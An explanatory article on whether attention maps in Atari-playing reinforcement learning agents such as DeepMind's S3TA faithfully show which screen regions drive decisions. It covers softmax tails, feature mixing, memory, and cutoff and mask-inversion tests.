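# Information leakage around attention bottlenecks in reinforcement learning agents

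## How attention bottlenecks are built into game-playing agents

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward in an environment, very often a video game. Modern agents process the raw screen image with large neural networks, and nobody can tell why an agent moved left by inspecting a million network parameters. One response is to build the agent around an attention bottleneck, a step through which all visual information is meant to pass before it reaches the part of the agent that picks actions. On every frame, this step assigns a weight to each location in the image. These weights form an attention map that can be laid over the screen, and researchers offer the map as a record of what went into the decision. Leakage occurs when the action depends on a region where the map shows little or no attention,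 which makes the map an unreliable record. Whether leakage can occur, and how much, depends on how the parts of the agent are connected.

### Policy, value estimate, features and memory

At each time step, the environment supplies an observation (here a video frame), the agent picks an action, and the environment returns a reward. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) gives the standard definitions of a policy, which assigns a probability to each action in the current situation, and a value function, which estimates how much reward the agent can expect from then on. Many agents compute both. The policy output, or actor, chooses the action, and the value output, or critic, helps during training to judge whether that action turned out better or worse than expected.

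Both outputs need a summary of the image, which a convolutional network usually provides. The network slides small filters across the image, and at each position a filter computes a weighted sum of the pixels beneath it. These sums form a new, coarser grid, and the next layer slides its own filters over that grid. The result is a feature map, a grid of feature cells that each hold a list of numbers (channels) describing the surrounding part of the image.

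A single frame does not show which way a ball is flying, so early Atari agents took the last four frames together as input. This leaves out anything older. A recurrent network, most often an LSTM (long short-term memory), instead carries an internal state from one time step to the next. Learned gates control how much of the old state the LSTM keeps, how much new input it adds and how much of the state it outputs. An action can then depend on something that left the screen long ago.

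### Queries, keys and values

An attention step works much like a catalogue lookup. The query is a vector (a list of numbers) that encodes what the agent currently needs. Each feature cell has a key, which is a vector of the same length as the query, and a value, which is a vector holding the cell's content. (These values are unrelated to the value estimate.) The step multiplies the query and each key entry by entry and adds up the products to get one match score per cell. The softmax function then divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives positive weights that add up to one. For example, match scores of 5, 2 and 0 become weights of about 0.947, 0.047 and 0.006.

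With soft attention, the step then reads a weighted average of the values over all cells, where some weights may be tiny but none is exactly zero. Hard attention reads only some cells and gives the rest a weight of exactly zero.

In *Deep Attention Recurrent Q-Network*, Sorokin, Seleznev and colleagues (2015) built both soft and hard attention into an Atari agent. Their convolutional network reduced each frame to a grid of 7 × 7 cells, and a small attention network scored the 49 cells from their content and the previous state of an LSTM. The soft version took a weighted average of the cells, which changes smoothly with the weights, so ordinary gradient training could adjust the whole agent. The hard version drew one cell at random. A random draw has no gradient, so the hard agent needed a noisier training rule, which makes the choice of a cell more likely when higher reward follows it. On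 the submarine game Seaquest, the soft agent averaged 7,263 points, the hard agent 3,005, and a standard network without attention 1,284. The hard agent never learned that the submarine has to come up for air. On Breakout, however, both attention agents did far worse than the standard network, scoring 11 and 20 points against its 241.

### The S3TA agent, step by step

Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019) took the soft version further in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*. Their DeepMind agent is called S3TA, for soft, spatial, sequential, top-down attention. Pham and Cangelosi (2025) still used it as the state-of-the-art baseline for interpretable agents in *Pay Attention to What and Where?*

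A colour frame $X$ of 210 × 160 pixels first goes through two convolutional layers. The first slides an 8 × 8 filter in steps of four pixels and produces 32 channels; the second slides a 4 × 4 filter in steps of two and produces 64. (The main text of the paper mentions three layers. The appendix, which gives the sizes, lists two, and two layers with these step lengths do yield the reported grid, since 210 and 160 divided by eight and rounded up make 27 and 20.) Next comes a convolutional LSTM, a memory network whose state $s_{\text{vis}}$ is itself a grid:

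$$O_{\text{vis}}(t),\; s_{\text{vis}}(t) = \text{vis}\big(X(t),\; s_{\text{vis}}(t-1)\big)$$

The output $O_{\text{vis}}$ has 27 × 20 = 540 cells with 128 channels each. The agent splits each cell's channels into 8 for the key and 120 for the value. It then attaches the same 64 spatial channels to both, a fixed pattern of waves that encodes the cell's position. The later sum over cells discards the image's layout, so without the spatial channels the rest of the agent could hardly distinguish a ghost in the top left corner from one in the bottom right. For the cell in row $i$ and column $j$, the complete key $K_{i,j}$ has 72 numbers and the complete value $V_{i,j}$ has 184.

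The queries come from the other end of the agent. A second LSTM, with 256 units, sits at the top and drives the choice of action. A three-layer network $Q$ takes the state of this LSTM from the previous time step and computes four queries of 72 numbers:

$$q^1, \dots, q^4 = Q\big(s_{\text{LSTM}}(t-1)\big)$$

Nothing from the current frame enters the queries. This is what "top-down" means in the name: what the agent has gathered so far determines what it searches for next. Each query $q^n$ then meets every key, and a softmax over space turns the match scores into an attention map $A^n$, one weight per cell:

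$$\tilde{A}^n_{i,j} = \sum_l q^n_l K_{i,j,l}, \qquad A^n_{i,j} = \frac{\exp(\tilde{A}^n_{i,j})}{\sum_{i',j'} \exp(\tilde{A}^n_{i',j'})}$$

The weights scale the values, and the agent adds the results up over all cells, channel by channel. Mott and colleagues call the sum an answer:

$$a^n_c = \sum_{i,j} A^n_{i,j} V_{i,j,c}$$

The sum is the bottleneck. It reduces 99,360 numbers (540 cells with 184 numbers each) to 736 (four answers with 184 numbers each). A query, its map and its answer make up one attention head, and S3TA has four heads working in parallel.

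The four answers pass through a two-layer network into the top LSTM, and with them go the four queries, the previous action and the previous reward. In the paper's notation, which leaves out the last two for brevity:

$$o(t),\; s_{\text{LSTM}}(t) = \text{LSTM}\big(a^1, \dots, a^4,\; q^1, \dots, q^4,\; s_{\text{LSTM}}(t-1)\big)$$

Small networks compute the policy and the value estimate from the output $o(t)$. Among the top LSTM's inputs, only the answers contain information from the current frame. The agent repeats each chosen action four times and does not process the frames in between.

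### What the bottleneck cost in play

Raw scores in different Atari games are not comparable, so researchers convert them to a human-normalised score, for which *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the formula

$$\frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}} \times 100\%$$

Mott and colleagues trained a separate S3TA agent for each of 57 games and compared it with two baseline agents without a bottleneck. Both baselines use a deeper convolutional network than S3TA does. The feedforward baseline computes its policy and value estimate directly from that network's output, while the LSTM baseline first passes the output through a 256-unit LSTM. Scores are scaled so that random play is 0% and a person with two hours of play is 100%.

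| Agent | Median over games | Mean over games |
|---|---|---|
| S3TA | 407.1% | 1,649.0% |
| Feedforward baseline | 284.5% | 1,479.5% |
| LSTM baseline | 45.0% | 1,222.0% |

The medians make S3TA look somewhat better than the game-by-game results do. It beat the feedforward baseline on 26 of the 57 games, lost on 26 and tied on five. Some wins and losses were very lopsided. S3TA scored 12.3% against the baseline's 5,885.2% on Chopper Command and 0.7% against 307.4% on Tennis, but 1,138.9% against 50.9% on Amidar. The LSTM baseline is a weak comparison, since it scored only 2.0% on Pong, where both other agents reached 118.1%. Because S3TA also differs from the baselines in its vision network, the comparison cannot isolate the bottleneck's effect. It does support the more modest conclusion that an agent with a bottleneck can play about as well across the whole set of games as one without.

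*Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* (Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues, 2019), which added an attention layer to a standard Atari network, noted that built-in interpretability often came with a marked drop in reward. An attention map from an agent that plays badly is of little use for understanding how capable agents decide. S3TA's scores have since been surpassed, and *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* lists agents with a mean score above 10,000%.

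Part of S3TA's performance comes from the top-down queries. Mott and colleagues trained two variants on seven games. One used learned queries that stay the same on every frame, and the other had no queries, so the weight of a cell depended only on the size of its key. The median score fell from 541.1% for the full agent to about 275% for both variants. Mott and colleagues report significant drops on six of the seven games, though the final scores on one of the six, Enduro, are practically equal. On Seaquest, the fixed-query variant beat the full agent, 1,435.9% to 28.2%. The full agent had scored 546.5% on Seaquest in the main comparison, so the score on any one game is poor evidence.

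### Related designs and present use

Other agents use different forms of attention. The recurrent Q-network of Sorokin and colleagues has a single map and no separate keys and values. Mask-based agents keep the layout of the feature map and multiply each cell by a weight between zero and one. *Visual Explanation using Attention Mechanism in Actor-Critic-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Itaya, Hirakawa and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent with one mask for the policy and another for the value estimate. Patch-selecting agents cut the image into patches and discard all but a few. *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents* (Tang, Nguyen and Ha, 2020) describes one such agent, AttentionAgent, which passes on only the positions of its ten highest-ranked patches.

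Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, treat attention as one of six families of methods for condensing raw observations, suited to tasks where only a few regions of the image matter. They say it speeds up learning and improves interpretability, but adds parameters and sometimes performs poorly in new settings or amid heavy distraction. Attention is often used to explain agents' behavior. Saulières found 32 works that explain agents' actions by highlighting parts of the image, and 15 of them rely on attention, more than on any other technique. Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization*, switch off individual attention weights mainly to help an agent trained on 200 levels of a game handle levels it has never seen, with the added benefit of showing which inputs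 the agent used.

### The claim of direct observation

Mott and colleagues show what S3TA attends to by laying each head's attention map over the game frame, with bright areas marking high weights. In most games, the bright areas follow the player's figure, the enemies and the score. In Ms. Pac-Man, they run along the corridors ahead of the player. In Space Invaders, they form two spots beside the ship, and when a bullet crosses one of them, the ship dodges the other way.

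Mott and colleagues conclude that the output of the attention step "allows direct observation of the information used by the agent" to select its actions. They contrast this with saliency methods for ordinary networks, which probe a trained agent from outside by blurring or otherwise disturbing a small part of the image and measuring how far the policy shifts. An attention map is part of the computation that produces the action, and Mott and colleagues argue that this gives more assurance that the attended regions really cause what the agent does. Four years earlier, Sorokin and colleagues had written more cautiously that attention can add "some degree of interpretability".

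Pham and Cangelosi complain that the maps are hard to understand in some games, including games where the agent outplays humans, and that different heads give inconsistent pictures of the same frame. A clearer display might address this. Mott and colleagues themselves acknowledge a more basic limitation. They write that the maps "do not necessarily tell the whole story of decision making", though they expose some of the agent's strategies. This is hard to reconcile with the claim of direct observation. If information from the current frame can reach the agent only through the answers, a map of their weights ought to account for whatever the frame contributed to the action. If it does not, then either information gets in by some other way, or the weight on a cell is a poor guide to which part of the image the cell's content came from.

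## What it would mean for attention to restrict a decision

The claim of direct observation relies on the word "bottleneck", which can mean at least three things. An attention step may limit how much information reaches the part of the agent that picks actions. It may limit which regions of the image this information comes from. Or it may produce a map from which a person can correctly read off those regions. An agent can have any one of these properties without the other two, but they are easy to confuse because a diagram of an agent like S3TA suggests all three.

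### Amount, source and readability

In information theory, a bottleneck is a limit on amount. Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, inserted such a limit into trained image classifiers. They replaced each feature $R$ at one layer of the network with a mixture

$$Z = \lambda R + (1-\lambda)\,\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is random noise with the feature's usual mean and variance, and $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 1$ the feature passes intact, and at $\lambda = 0$ only noise passes. They then searched for the values of $\lambda$ that let through as little information as possible while the classifier kept its answer, and estimated what remained in bits. On a photograph of monkeys, up to 3 bits per pixel remained on the faces and almost none on a tree.

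For Tang and colleagues, attention restricts a decision by limiting which parts of the image it can use. Their AttentionAgent cuts a 96 × 96 image into 529 overlapping patches and drops all but ten, which leaves it "temporarily blind to other signals". They also claim that the agent's policies are "directly interpretable in pixel space".

Some hypothetical agents show that each property can occur without the others. One agent reduces the whole screen to its average brightness. Only a single number passes through, but every pixel contributes to it, so a map with one bright spot would be wrong. Another agent copies all 50,400 colour values from the left half of an Atari frame and uses nothing from the right half. This limits the source but does little to limit the amount. If the agent also shuffles the locations before displaying its map, the source is still limited, but the map highlights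 the wrong places. An agent that weights every location equally and displays a uniformly grey map has an accurate map but no restriction of any kind.

### How much passes through S3TA

S3TA shrinks its visual input about 88-fold, from 64,800 numbers to 736. Its attention sum takes in 99,360 numbers, but only 64,800 of them vary with the image (540 cells with 120 content values each). The rest are position channels, which are the same on every frame. The 736 numbers in the four answers include the position channels, because their weighted averages change whenever the attention map changes.

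The 736 numbers can hold far more information than the agent needs to choose an action. According to *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced the software in which S3TA plays, an Atari joystick allows 18 actions. Naming one of 18 takes $\log_2 18 \approx 4.2$ bits. This is an upper limit, because the software offers fewer actions in many games. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) gives the example of Phoenix, which has eight actions, so 3 bits are enough. In the usual 32-bit format, 736 numbers can hold 23,552 bits, more than 5,000 times what choosing an action requires.

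The usable capacity is smaller, because a trained network does not use every digit of every number, but the margin is still very large. The answers contain more numbers than the feature map has cells, so by count alone each cell could have its own number. Averaging over cells need not destroy this detail. Mott and colleagues point out that even a head with widely spread attention can preserve information if different cells write to different channels.

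The attention step is not the narrowest point in the agent, since the layers after it have 512, 256, 256 and 128 units. The 128-unit layer's size doesn't show which part of the screen mattered, because a small layer can still carry information from any region. One bit from a corner of the screen, such as whether an enemy is there, can be enough to reverse a decision. If S3TA's attention excludes anything, it must do so through where the weights fall and what the cells contain.

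### Dependence by intervention

To say that a region was excluded, one needs a definition of what it is for an action to depend on it. Let $x$ be the current frame and $m$ everything else the agent brings to the decision, such as its memory and its last action and reward. The policy $\pi(a \mid x, m)$ gives the probability of each action $a$. The action depends on a region $R$ if there is some other frame $x'$, identical to $x$ everywhere outside $R$, for which

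$$\pi(\cdot \mid x', m) \neq \pi(\cdot \mid x, m)$$

Leakage means that changing a region the attention map shows as unattended, with all else fixed, can change the agent's action distribution. The total variation distance measures the size of this change on a scale from 0 to 1. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of action probabilities.

The definition compares distributions because an agent that samples its actions at random may act differently on the same frame. It includes any change that *can* alter the distribution, so even if blurring a ghost has no effect, the decision may still depend on the ghost, since removing or moving it might have one. Strictly, a change of one part in a billion counts as dependence. In practice, one also has to consider how large the effect is and whether the altered frame could occur in the game.

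This way of thinking about causes comes from the philosopher James Woodward. On his account, a causal explanation must describe what would have happened if things had been different, and we find that out through a "surgical" intervention, which changes one variable and holds the others constant. *Why Attention is Not Explanation* (Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten, 2020) applied this account to attention in language models.

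Grimsley and colleagues object to experiments that intervene on attention weights. They argue that nobody can change the weights in isolation, because earlier layers compute them along with everything else, and that attention weights therefore cannot give causal explanations at all.

This objection does not apply to image regions, because pixels are the agent's input and no earlier layer computes them. An experimenter can overwrite one region without changing the rest of the frame or the agent's memory.

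A decision can depend on information it doesn't need. Schulz and colleagues can guarantee that a region assigned zero bits is not necessary for the classifier's answer, but they note that the classifier might still use that region when no noise is added. Similarly, if two warning lights always flash together, an agent could manage with only one of them but still respond to a change in either.

Dependence also differs from correlation. Suppose a Pong agent attends to the ball but not the opponent's paddle, and uses only the ball to choose its moves. Because the paddle follows the ball, its position will predict the agent's moves quite well over many recorded frames. But repainting the paddle elsewhere without changing the ball leaves the action distribution the same, so there is no leakage. Conversely, a corner that is black in every recorded frame correlates with nothing, but an enemy placed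 there might change the action.

### From map to decision in five premises

With this definition, the inference from a dark area on the map to "the agent did not use this" becomes an argument with five premises:

1. The action uses only the output of the attention step.
2. Unattended locations contribute nothing to that output.
3. Each feature cell describes only the image at its own place.
4. Which locations the agent attended to says nothing about the others.
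5. Nothing carries over from earlier frames.

Suppose all five premises hold, and someone changes only an unattended region. Only the feature cells at that region change (premise 3), and the attention weights stay the same (premise 4). The changed cells still contribute nothing to the output of the attention step (premise 2), so that output does not change, and neither does the action distribution (premise 1). Premise 5 extends this conclusion to the region's past content. Without it, the agent may be acting on something it read from that region a second ago, even if the region's present content makes no difference.

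Each route for leakage breaks one of the premises:

| Premise | What breaks it | S3TA | AttentionAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Only the attention output counts | Skip paths around the attention weights | Holds for the current frame | Holds for the current frame |
| 2. Unattended locations contribute nothing | Small leftover weights | Fails, perhaps only slightly | Holds |
| 3. Cells describe only their own place | Feature cells that mix in their surroundings | Fails | Holds |
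| 4. The choice of locations says nothing about the rest | Position codes; the choice of patches itself | Fails | Fails |
| 5. Nothing carries over | Recurrent memory and queries computed from it | Fails | Fails |

Premise 4 is the least obvious. If a ghost in the corner would have drawn the attention weights, then weights that lie elsewhere show that no ghost is there. AttentionAgent is an extreme case. It compares raw patches, so no patch contains information about its surroundings, and it drops the content of the patches it doesn't select. But it scores all 529 patches to select ten, and the controller receives only the coordinates of those ten from the frame, so the coordinates can still carry information about the discarded patches.

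Even if all five premises held, they would support only the conclusion that dark areas did not matter. A bright area may still be irrelevant, because the later layers can fail to use what the attention step takes from it.

### The whole screen in one cell

If a single premise fails, attention may restrict a decision very little. For example, an agent could have no memory and use hard attention, but have a vision network deep enough for every cell to receive information from the entire screen. In training, the network could learn to encode a summary of the game in the top-left cell, and attention could learn to put all its weight on that cell in every frame. With 120 channels, the cell would have room for the coordinates of 60 objects.

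Premises 1, 2 and 5 hold exactly. Premise 4 also holds, because a choice that never varies carries no information. Only premise 3 fails, yet the action depends on the whole screen while the attention map shows one bright dot in an empty corner.

A viewer would probably be suspicious of that dot, but would find it harder to suspect anything if the network kept its summary in whichever cell lies under the player's figure. The attention map would then follow the player, as one expects of a sensible agent. Training for reward does not prevent this, because the score does not depend on where the network stores a fact. S3TA's small filters cannot gather the full screen into one cell within a single frame, but larger networks can.

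Something close to this happens in vision transformers, which process images by passing information between patches through repeated attention layers. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) reports that large models store information about the whole image in the vectors of a few plain background patches. In one model, about 2% of the patch vectors were abnormally large. A simple classifier could recover a patch's position from 22.8% of these vectors, compared with 41.7% of the normal ones. But on a benchmark of car photographs, a single abnormal vector could be used to classify the image correctly 85.2% of the time, compared with 10.8% for a normal one.

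Darcet and colleagues gave the models extra storage slots, called registers, which removed the odd bright spots from the attention maps. The cleaner maps were not always more accurate. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, found that the largest models now drew their description of the image mainly from the registers, which the map leaves out. In one example, the part of the output that came from the patches had a similarity of −0.0092 to the full output, so the two were practically unrelated. In the smaller models, the patches accounted for almost all of the output.

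The one-cell agent is clearly more than a thought experiment, but these image models were trained without any game, so they prove nothing about S3TA. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) also reports that convolutional networks, the type S3TA uses, are much less prone to putting whole-image content in the background.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Language researchers had debated the same inference before S3TA appeared. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied text classifiers in which an LSTM reads the words in both directions before an attention step weights them. They compared the attention weights with how strongly the prediction responded to each word, using a rank correlation that ranges from 0 for no agreement to 1 for full agreement. The correlation averaged 0.37 for film reviews and about 0.1 for distinguishing hockey posts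 from baseball posts.

They also looked for different attention weights that would leave the prediction unchanged, and often found them. In one negative film review, they could move the attention from "waste" to "was" with practically no effect on the output.

The most telling result for game-playing agents came when Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately. The correlation rose to about 0.65 on both tasks, as one would expect if the failure of premise 3 were a large part of the problem. The measure held the attention weights fixed, so it missed any influence a word has through them. But deleting words one at a time, which lets the weights change, also favoured the simple encoder.

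*Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) replied that attention offers an explanation, though not necessarily the only one. Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately for each text, independently of the network that normally computes them. Some of the tasks also hardly needed attention. On one news task, the model scored 0.960 with equal weights for all words and 0.964 with learned weights.

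Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained whole models to imitate the original predictions with different attention. This worked, though the new weights differed less from the originals than in the earlier experiments. On film reviews, a simple word-by-word classifier scored 0.700 with the substitute weights and 0.905 with the originals, so learned attention had evidently captured real information about the words. They concluded that whether attention explains a prediction depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation, which makes sense to people, or a faithful one, which describes what the model actually did.

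Later work mostly kept this distinction and turned to interventions. *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) recounts experiments by Serrano and Smith in which removing the highest attention weight often left the prediction unchanged, although high weights still tended to matter more than low ones. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) describes a training method that lowers the attention on chosen words while the model still relies on them. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, conclude that attention gives a partial but valuable signal when researchers test it causally. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still calls the question contested.

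## Small weights on regions that look unattended

Soft attention never strictly satisfies the second of the five premises, that unattended locations contribute nothing to the output of the attention step. Softmax computes each weight from an exponential, which is always positive, so even the worst-matching cell adds a little of its content to the output. (In 32-bit arithmetic, a weight rounds to zero only when the cell's match score is roughly 90 to 100 below the best one.) One cell's contribution may be harmless, but S3TA has 540 cells, so even when the attention map has a single bright spot, the output includes small contributions from more than 500 cells outside it.

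### How dark cells can outweigh a bright one

Suppose that one cell has the best match score and the other 539 all score lower by the same gap $\Delta$. Each of the others then has $e^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the best cell, and together they hold this share of the total:

$$\frac{539\,e^{-\Delta}}{1 + 539\,e^{-\Delta}}$$

| Gap in match score | Weight of each other cell, relative to the peak | Share of the total held by all 539 |
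|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.5% | 98.6% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 78.4% |
| 8 | 0.03% | 15.3% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 2.4% |
| 12 | 0.0006% | 0.3% |

At a gap of 5, every cell except the peak looks black. On a 256-level scale with the peak at full brightness, each is less than two levels above zero. Yet together these cells hold 78% of the weight. At a gap of 10 they look much the same but hold only 2.4%, so a viewer cannot tell the two cases apart from the map.

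Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, derive the general rule. If $k$ of $n$ cells share the high score, they hold at least a share $c$ of the weight only when

$$\Delta \geq \ln\left(\frac{n-k}{k}\cdot\frac{c}{1-c}\right)$$

One S3TA cell needs a gap of about 6.3 to hold half the weight, and 10.9 to hold 99%. A finer grid needs a larger gap. If the grid had one cell for each of the 33,600 pixels in an Atari frame, a cell would need a gap of 10.4 to hold even half.

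Trained networks do not always reach such gaps. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) gave two of Google's Gemma language models a file of about 4,000 tokens of program code and measured the spread between the highest and lowest match scores in each attention head. The average spread was 5.69 in the smaller model and 5.82 in the larger one, though the largest spreads in individual heads were 14.78 and 32.74 respectively. With 540 cells and a spread of 5.69, no single cell could hold more than about 35% of the weight. Veličković and colleagues also prove that if the spread stays bounded, every weight must shrink towards zero as the number of items grows.

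Training can settle on a suitable gap more easily in S3TA than in a language model, because S3TA's grid always has 540 cells. Mott and colleagues mention that its match scores often differ by very large amounts. The Gemma figures are therefore weak evidence about S3TA's actual gaps, but they are a good reason not to assume a gap of 10.

A heavy tail of small weights can also make a network's answers wrong. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, trained six small attention networks on the card game SET, where the task was to decide whether any two cards on the table complete a set with a card in hand. The networks trained with 8 cards on the table, which form 28 pairs. With 364 cards there are 66,066 pairs, and accuracy fell to 72.0%. Multiplying all the match scores by 2, 4 and 8, with no retraining, raised accuracy to 83.1%, 98.7% and 99.7%. The networks had mostly ranked the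 pairs correctly, but the many wrong pairs together took too much weight from the right one.

### What the tail can carry

The 78% figure overstates the danger for a single small object. At a gap of 5, each dark cell holds about 0.15% of the total weight, so an enemy that covers four cells accounts for 0.6%. If the enemy vanishes and the weights don't change, the answer changes by 0.6% of the difference between the old and new value vectors.

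Small weights can still pass on a pattern that is spread over many cells. If every cell containing an enemy has the same value in one channel, the sum in that channel rises with the number of enemies, wherever they are. An agent could then play more cautiously when many enemies remain, even though its attention map shows only one bright spot, on the player's ship.

Even a very small contribution from the background can matter if later layers amplify it. The attention step sums the weighted values separately in each channel, and the bright cell's value may be at or near zero in some channels. The sum in those channels then comes almost entirely from the background, and the next layer can multiply it by a hundred. S3TA adds no random noise at this point that would mask a faint signal. A low weight makes it harder for the agent to learn to depend on the background in this way, but does not rule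 it out.

### Weight and size of the value vector

Each cell adds its weight multiplied by its value vector to the answer, but the attention map shows only the weight. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi and colleagues (2020) measured both factors in the language model BERT. The length of the transformed value vectors typically varied by about 22% around its average, and in the most variable head the longest was 13 times the shortest. The two factors often offset each other. BERT puts very large weights on the marker that separates two passages of text, but the marker's vectors are short where its weights are large (a rank correlation of −0.69), so it contributes little. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the length of the weighted vector instead of the weight alone.

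The same thing happens with images. According to *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026), a few image patches in some models that process images and text receive 29% to 77% of the attention within the image, but contribute only 3% to 16% of the output vector's length. Removing their contribution hardly changes the vector's direction. These patches would be the brightest part of the image on a map of the attention weights.

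The opposite error is more serious for leakage. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) gives the example of an item with a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 20. That item contributes a vector of length 2, twice the most that an item with a value vector of length 1 could contribute with all the attention on it.

In S3TA, a dark cell at a gap of 5 would need content values 148 times as large as the bright cell's to contribute equally. A standard convolutional LSTM outputs only numbers between −1 and 1, so the bright cell's values would have to be close to zero. That can easily happen in a single channel but is less likely in all 120 at once. Mott and colleagues show the weights but not the sizes of the values, so their maps cannot establish whether a dark cell contributes as much as a bright one.

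### The cutoff test on S3TA

Mott and colleagues write that unattended areas have weights "very close to zero", and conclude that little information from them enters the sum. As the calculation above shows, this does not follow from the size of the individual weights. But they also ran a test that bears on the total. They took trained agents, set every weight below a fraction $t$ of the head's highest weight to zero, and rescaled the rest to add up to one:

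$$\tilde{A}_{i,j} = \begin{cases} A_{i,j} & \text{if } A_{i,j} \geq t \cdot \max A \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad A'_{i,j} = \frac{\tilde{A}_{i,j}}{\sum_{i',j'} \tilde{A}_{i',j'}}$$

With $t = 0.1$, the cutoff removes every cell whose match score is more than 2.3 below the best. The agents played four games, 15 times with the cutoff and 15 times without it.

| Game | Score with the cutoff, relative to the uncut agent |
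|---|---|
| Breakout | 88% ± 11 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 89% ± 13 |
| Seaquest | 116% ± 29 |
| Space Invaders | 98% ± 12 |

Some algebra shows what the cutoff does to an answer. Let $\delta$ be the total weight removed, $d$ the weighted average of the removed value vectors, and $a$ and $a'$ the answers before and after. Then

$$a - a' = \delta\,(d - a')$$

If no value vector is longer than $B$, the difference is at most $2B\delta$. *EntmaxKV* (Duarte, Couceiro and Treviso, 2026) proves this limit for language models that skip part of their stored text to save time. At a gap of 10, $\delta$ is 0.024, so the answer can shift by at most 5% of the length of the longest value vector. At a gap of 5, $\delta$ is 0.78, and the cutoff could replace most of the answer.

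If S3TA's heads resembled the example with a gap of 5, removing the dark cells would have given its later layers answers quite unlike those they had trained on, and the agent would probably have played much worse. Instead, it kept most of its score in all four games. Either the dark cells held little weight in total, or their average content was so similar to that of the bright cells that removing them made little difference. Both possibilities suggest that S3TA did not depend heavily on a faint background signal.

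The figures only weakly support the statement by Mott and colleagues that performance does not degrade. If the uncertainties are standard errors, as seems likely, the data are still compatible with a loss of a third in Breakout or Ms. Pac-Man. Pooling the four games by their precision gives about 93% ± 7, so the average loss could be anywhere from zero to a fifth.

The score can also miss changes in an agent's behavior. In Breakout, the paddle can take a different path and still hit the ball, which leaves the score unchanged. Comparing the agent's action probabilities with and without the cutoff on the same recorded frames would be a more sensitive test of what it depends on. Even an agent that can play well without the dark cells may still use them when they are available.

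The cutoff removes nothing from a sufficiently diffuse head. In the example with a gap of 2, each of the other 539 cells has 13.5% of the peak weight, so the cutoff keeps them all, and together they hold almost 99% of the total. Such heads exist in S3TA. Mott and colleagues plot the weights for one frame each of Ms. Pac-Man and Space Invaders, and in both games some heads are sharply peaked while others are spread out. They interpret this as a mixture of local and more general queries. For the general queries, the cutoff test provides little evidence about what the dim areas of the map contribute.

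Finally, the test changes only the weights. The surviving cells still contain whatever the vision network put into them, and the agent keeps its memory, so the test does not measure leakage through the other routes.

### Sigmoid masks and the inversion test

The agent of Itaya and colleagues, called Mask-Attention A3C, computes its weights differently. (A3C is a method that trains many copies of an actor-critic agent in parallel.) A small layer converts the channels of each feature cell into one score $z$, and the sigmoid function turns this score into a mask value $M$, by which the agent multiplies the cell's features $F$:

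$$M = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad F' = F \cdot M$$

The sigmoid, like the exponential, never reaches zero. But the mask values do not have to add up to one, so one can rise without the others falling, and the whole screen can be bright or dark at once.

A sigmoid mask leaves every cell in its place, which prevents hundreds of low-weight cells from drowning out a high-weight one but makes any single low-weight cell easier to recover. A cell with a weight of 0.05 passes on its features at 5% of their original size, without mixing them with those of other cells. The next layer has separate connections for each position, so it can undo the mask there by multiplying by 20. A low-weight region on a sigmoid mask is therefore weaker evidence of disuse than a region with equally low weights on a softmax map with a light tail.

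To check whether the mask matters, Itaya and colleagues replaced $M$ with $1 - M$ in the policy branch of trained agents, so a cell at 0.9 dropped to 0.1 and one at 0.05 rose to 0.95. The table gives scores, averaged over 100 episodes, for the agent with masks on both the policy and the value estimate. The last column shows how much of the agent's lead over random play remained after the inversion.

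| Game | Normal mask | Inverted mask | Random play | Lead over random play kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 640.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.1% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 5,314.1 | 194.4 | 247.8 | none |
| Space Invaders | 19,212.5 | 420.2 | 142.1 | 1.5% |
| Beamrider | 27,671.1 | 2,063.9 | 356.5 | 6.3% |
| Fishing Derby | 34.3 | −74.7 | −93.1 | 14.4% |
| Seaquest | 6,701.9 | 280.6 | 82.8 | 3.0% |

Itaya and colleagues report that mean scores fell by more than 90% in all six games, and conclude that the mask marks areas useful for scoring. Scores in Fishing Derby can be negative, so their 99% for that game is not an ordinary percentage. It matches a calculation that first shifts all scores so that the inverted agent scores 1. In Beamrider, the inverted agent still scored well above random play, as did a second agent with a mask on the policy alone, which scored 1,554.2.

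Scores would collapse under inversion whether or not the agent used the dark regions, so the collapse does not show that those regions were unused. Inversion dims the attended cells and amplifies the others, in the example from 0.05 to 0.95, or 19-fold, which gives the policy layers input unlike any they received in training. An agent that ignored the dark regions would fail because it lost the bright ones and received amplified, irrelevant features. An agent that relied on faint signals from the dark regions would also fail, because those signals would be 19 times too strong.

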